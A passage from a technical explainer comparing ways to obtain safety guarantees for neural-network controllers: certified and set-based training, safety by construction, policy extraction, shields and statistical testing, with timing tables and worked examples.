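| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 7.3 min + 94 s | 11.8 min + 5.3 s | 2.0 times |
| Path tracking | 12.4 min + 39 s | 3.3 min + 3.0 s | 1.1 times |
| Planar quadrotor | 8.1 min + 1.1 h | 1.5 h + 49 s | 16 times |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 7.5 min + 8.9 h | 2.0 h + 0.8 h | 164 times |

Certified training cut verification time on the ordinary planar quadrotor from over an hour to under a minute, but the rest of the process took longer, and the total rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours. The certified region was also much larger. On the version with lidar, the total fell from 9.0 to 2.8 hours.

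Part of the gain came from passing the boxes to the verifier. Without them, the ordinary quadrotor took 144 seconds to verify instead of 49, and verification of the lidar version had not finished after 12 hours. Li and colleagues report a smaller gain for a planar quadrotor, which was five times as fast to verify with certified training.

Faster verification is especially useful when a team has to repeat the proof without retraining, for example after someone finds a bug in the verifier. But certified training doesn't guarantee that a controller will pass. Shi and colleagues recommend training further if the final verification fails, and warn that their method may still not handle systems with many state variables. Their controllers are also small, with eight units in each hidden layer.

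The same idea works with reachable sets, which are the sets of states the system could enter. At every training step, *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* computes these sets and penalizes any that overlap an obstacle, miss the goal or grow too large. In one test, two policies drove a simulated vehicle almost identically, but one had been trained with a much stronger penalty on set size. A fast verifier computed much tighter sets for that policy because training had favored behavior that was easy to bound.

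Training took 45 seconds for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with two state variables, compared with 188 seconds for an earlier method that estimated the effect of each weight change numerically. For a simulated quadrotor with six state variables, the computed sets stayed clear of two obstacles for all 20 steps. However, the penalties only discourage violations, so a team still has to check the finished policy.

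### The navigation comparison

The ARCH-COMP navigation task was designed to show how training affects verification. Its two policies have the same size, with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units each. They differ in whether training used single states or, in set-based training, whole sets of them. Sasaki and colleagues report these results for 2026:

| Tool | Standard training | Set-based training |
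|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, with 640 pieces | 22 s, with 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | Could not verify | 7.6 s |
| immrax | – | 33 s, with 225 pieces |

CORA was about 180 times as fast on the policy trained on sets, and CROWN-Reach was six times as fast. The JuliaReach result matters more in the cost model because the change in training turned a failed round into a pass. A team using only JuliaReach would have had to diagnose the first policy even though its behavior was fine.

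The comparison still covers only two policies, so luck in training may explain part of the difference. The competition report also lists no training times, so the total time saved is unknown.

### Guarantees by construction

A designer can sometimes choose a policy structure that is safe or stable whatever its weights are. Training then can't produce a policy that fails that requirement, so p is 1 for it.

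The halving example shows how this works. Its plant is x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5·π(x(t)). Let N be any neural network, and define the policy as

π(x) = x·(1 + 0.8·tanh(N(x)))

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the action lies between 0.2x and 1.8x. The next state is then between 0.1x and 0.9x. Every step brings the system at least 10% closer to zero, so a system that starts at 1 is within 0.1 of zero after at most 22 steps, whatever N outputs.

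The drawback is that the formula restricts what the policy can do. The best action in this example is 2x, which takes the system to zero in a single step, but the formula excludes it. With the strongest action the formula allows, the system needs three steps to get from 1 to 0.001. A designer could replace 0.8 with 0.99 to get closer to the best action, but the guaranteed rate of approach to zero would then fall from 10% per step to 0.5%.

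Finding such a formula is easy here because the plant has one state variable and a linear equation. For a quadrotor or a car, someone has to work out a suitable form from the equations of motion, and a new plant may need a different form. The guarantee also covers only the property built into the form. In the halving example, stability doesn't imply that the system avoids an obstacle on its way to zero.

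### Extracting a simpler policy

A team can train a network without restrictions, then fit a short program or a decision tree to its actions and deploy that instead. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the state, such as whether the position is below 1.4, and each branch ends in a fixed action. The verifier can then check the branches one at a time instead of approximating a network.

In the wall example, the network with w = 1.5 approaches the wall at x = 2 ever more slowly without reaching it. A very simple tree could replace it:

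- Below 1.4 m, drive at 1 m/s.
- From 1.4 m on, stop.

At 1 m/s, the vehicle covers half a metre between decisions, so from below 1.4 m it can't get past 1.9 m, which completes the safety proof. But a vehicle that starts at zero stops at 1.5 m, half a metre short of the wall. Adding a branch that drives at 0.3 m/s between 1.4 and 1.8 m brings it to 1.8 m. This is still safe because no step from that range goes past 1.95 m. More branches follow the network more closely but take longer to check.

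Kresse and colleagues certified a grid policy for docking, while the full problem for the ARCH-COMP network remains open, which suggests how much this form can help verification. They trained the policy directly instead of extracting it from a network. A policy with a simple form can still be very large, as were both the docking grid and the lookup table that the ACAS Xu networks replaced.

A proof for the extracted policy does not cover the network it came from, so the team has to deploy the extracted policy. If the team later retrains the network, it has to extract and verify a new policy.

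### Shields

A shield is a filter, like the one Clement and colleagues tested, that replaces any action that could lead to a violation. In the vehicle and wall example, a shield could set the speed to zero whenever the proposed speed would take the vehicle to 1.95 m or beyond. The vehicle then never hits the wall, whatever the network proposes. With the original unsafe network, it drives to 1.5 m and stops.

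That shield is simple because the vehicle can stop at once. A car that needs 25 m to brake requires a shield that acts much earlier, along with a proven backup controller. Designing these can be as hard as verifying a policy, but the team has to do it only once for a given plant and requirement. If the shield takes 200 hours to build and replaces a loop that takes 34 hours per update, it saves time overall by the sixth update.

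A shield has drawbacks during operation too. It has to finish its calculation before each action is due, which leaves one second in docking but only 0.02 seconds for the ARCH-COMP cart-pole. It also overrides the policy. In Clement and colleagues' racing test, the backup controller drove more than half the time. When the backup takes over that often, performance depends heavily on how good it is.

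Anisimov and colleagues object that a shield doesn't make the policy itself safe and can hide that retraining has made it worse. If an update doubles the number of dangerous actions the policy proposes, the shield may still block all of them. The team would then see no accidents, but counting how often the shield overrides the policy would reveal the change.

### Statistical guarantees

A statistical guarantee gives up certainty in exchange for a method that needs only a simulator. It has the form: with confidence 1 − δ, the probability of a violation is at most ε. The number of independent runs that must all succeed, N, comes from the same formula as RF-ProVe's sample size, with R = 1 − ε:

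N = ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

For a confidence of 99.9%, and assuming that one processor simulates ten runs per second, the cost is:

| Highest failure probability | Runs needed, all successful | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 688 | About 1 minute |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6,905 | 12 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 6.9 million | 8 days |
| 1 in a billion | 6.9 billion | 22 years |

Statistical testing can handle systems that are far too complex for a proof, because the number of runs it needs, N, doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables. But each tenfold reduction in the permitted failure rate takes ten times as many runs, so an extreme guarantee requires far more testing than a moderate one.

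In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) use such tests inside a training loop. They begin with a region of starting states derived from a simplified linear model of the system. They train a policy on a set of simulated scenarios, then test it on new ones. Any scenario it fails joins the training set. Once the policy passes, they enlarge the region and repeat.

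The final regions were 6.14 times as large as those certified by conventional control methods for a cart-pole, and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. The policies also worked on a real cart-pole and quadrotor, including under strong disturbances, and outperformed the conventional and learned controllers they were compared with.

These ratios compare two kinds of guarantee. No state in a mathematically certified region fails as long as the model holds, while a small share may fail in a statistically verified one, which alone makes a larger region easier to obtain. The statistical result also covers only runs of a fixed length, with starting states and disturbances drawn as they were in the test. If real missions often start from the states where the policy fails, the actual failure rate could be much higher than ε.

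Repeated testing also weakens the confidence, because each policy that should fail has its own chance of passing by luck. A team that tests ten policies can compensate by dividing δ by ten for each test. If δ starts at 0.1%, this raises N by only a third.

### Choosing between the approaches

| Approach | Main cost | When the team pays | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification after training | Failed rounds and their diagnosis | After training and after each update | Proof for the finished policy |
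| Certified or set-based training | More computation per training step | During training | The same proof, once a final check succeeds |
| Safety or stability by construction | A restricted policy and analysis of the plant | Before training | Proof for every choice of weights |
| Extraction of a simpler policy | Some loss of performance | After training and after each update | Proof for the simpler policy only |
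| Shield | A backup controller and overridden actions | Before deployment and at every step | Proof for the system with its shield |
| Statistical testing | Simulated runs | After training and after each update | A limit on the failure rate, at a stated confidence |

All the proofs in the table depend on the plant model, and the statistical limit depends on the simulator.

Verification after training works with any training method, including one that a supplier keeps secret, because the verifier needs only the finished network. Training can also optimize for performance alone, without penalties or limits on the policy's form that might rule out the best policy. The verifier also provides an independent check, since a mistake in the training program can't make a bad policy pass a sound verifier.

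Supporters of verification during training reply that this freedom lasts only until the first failure. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* points out that either a real violation or loose bounds can prevent a proof, and the team may have to change the policy anyway. In the docking redesign, the changes restricted the policy as much as they would have if made at the start. Curcio and colleagues add that verification after training doesn't provide a way to improve a failing policy.

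The argument about independence is stronger, but it doesn't require leaving verification out of training. Shi and colleagues use the verifier's bounds to train the policy, then run a full verification afterward. Their training program and α,β-CROWN both rely on the auto_LiRPA library, so a bug there could affect both. A final check with an unrelated tool would restore independence, although a policy trained to suit one verifier may be harder for another to verify. In the navigation task, at least, all four tools verified the policy trained on sets.

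For a small policy that already exists, verification is usually worth trying once. The attempt takes 4 hours in the illustrative example, and even a failure helps the team estimate p. The result also helps the team decide what to do next. If the verifier returns "unknown" and simulations find no violation, certified or set-based training is a natural choice, because the verifier's bounds are probably too loose. If the verifier keeps finding real violations in new places, further rounds may take more work than adding a shield, especially if a simple and safe backup action exists.

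If a policy needs frequent updates, a method whose guarantee still holds after each update is preferable. Guarantees from a shield or by construction hold for any new weights, and a certified range of weights covers updates that stay within it. A full proof may be infeasible for systems that have many state variables or take camera images as input. Statistical testing is then often the practical choice, if a failure rate of one in a thousand or one in a million is acceptable.
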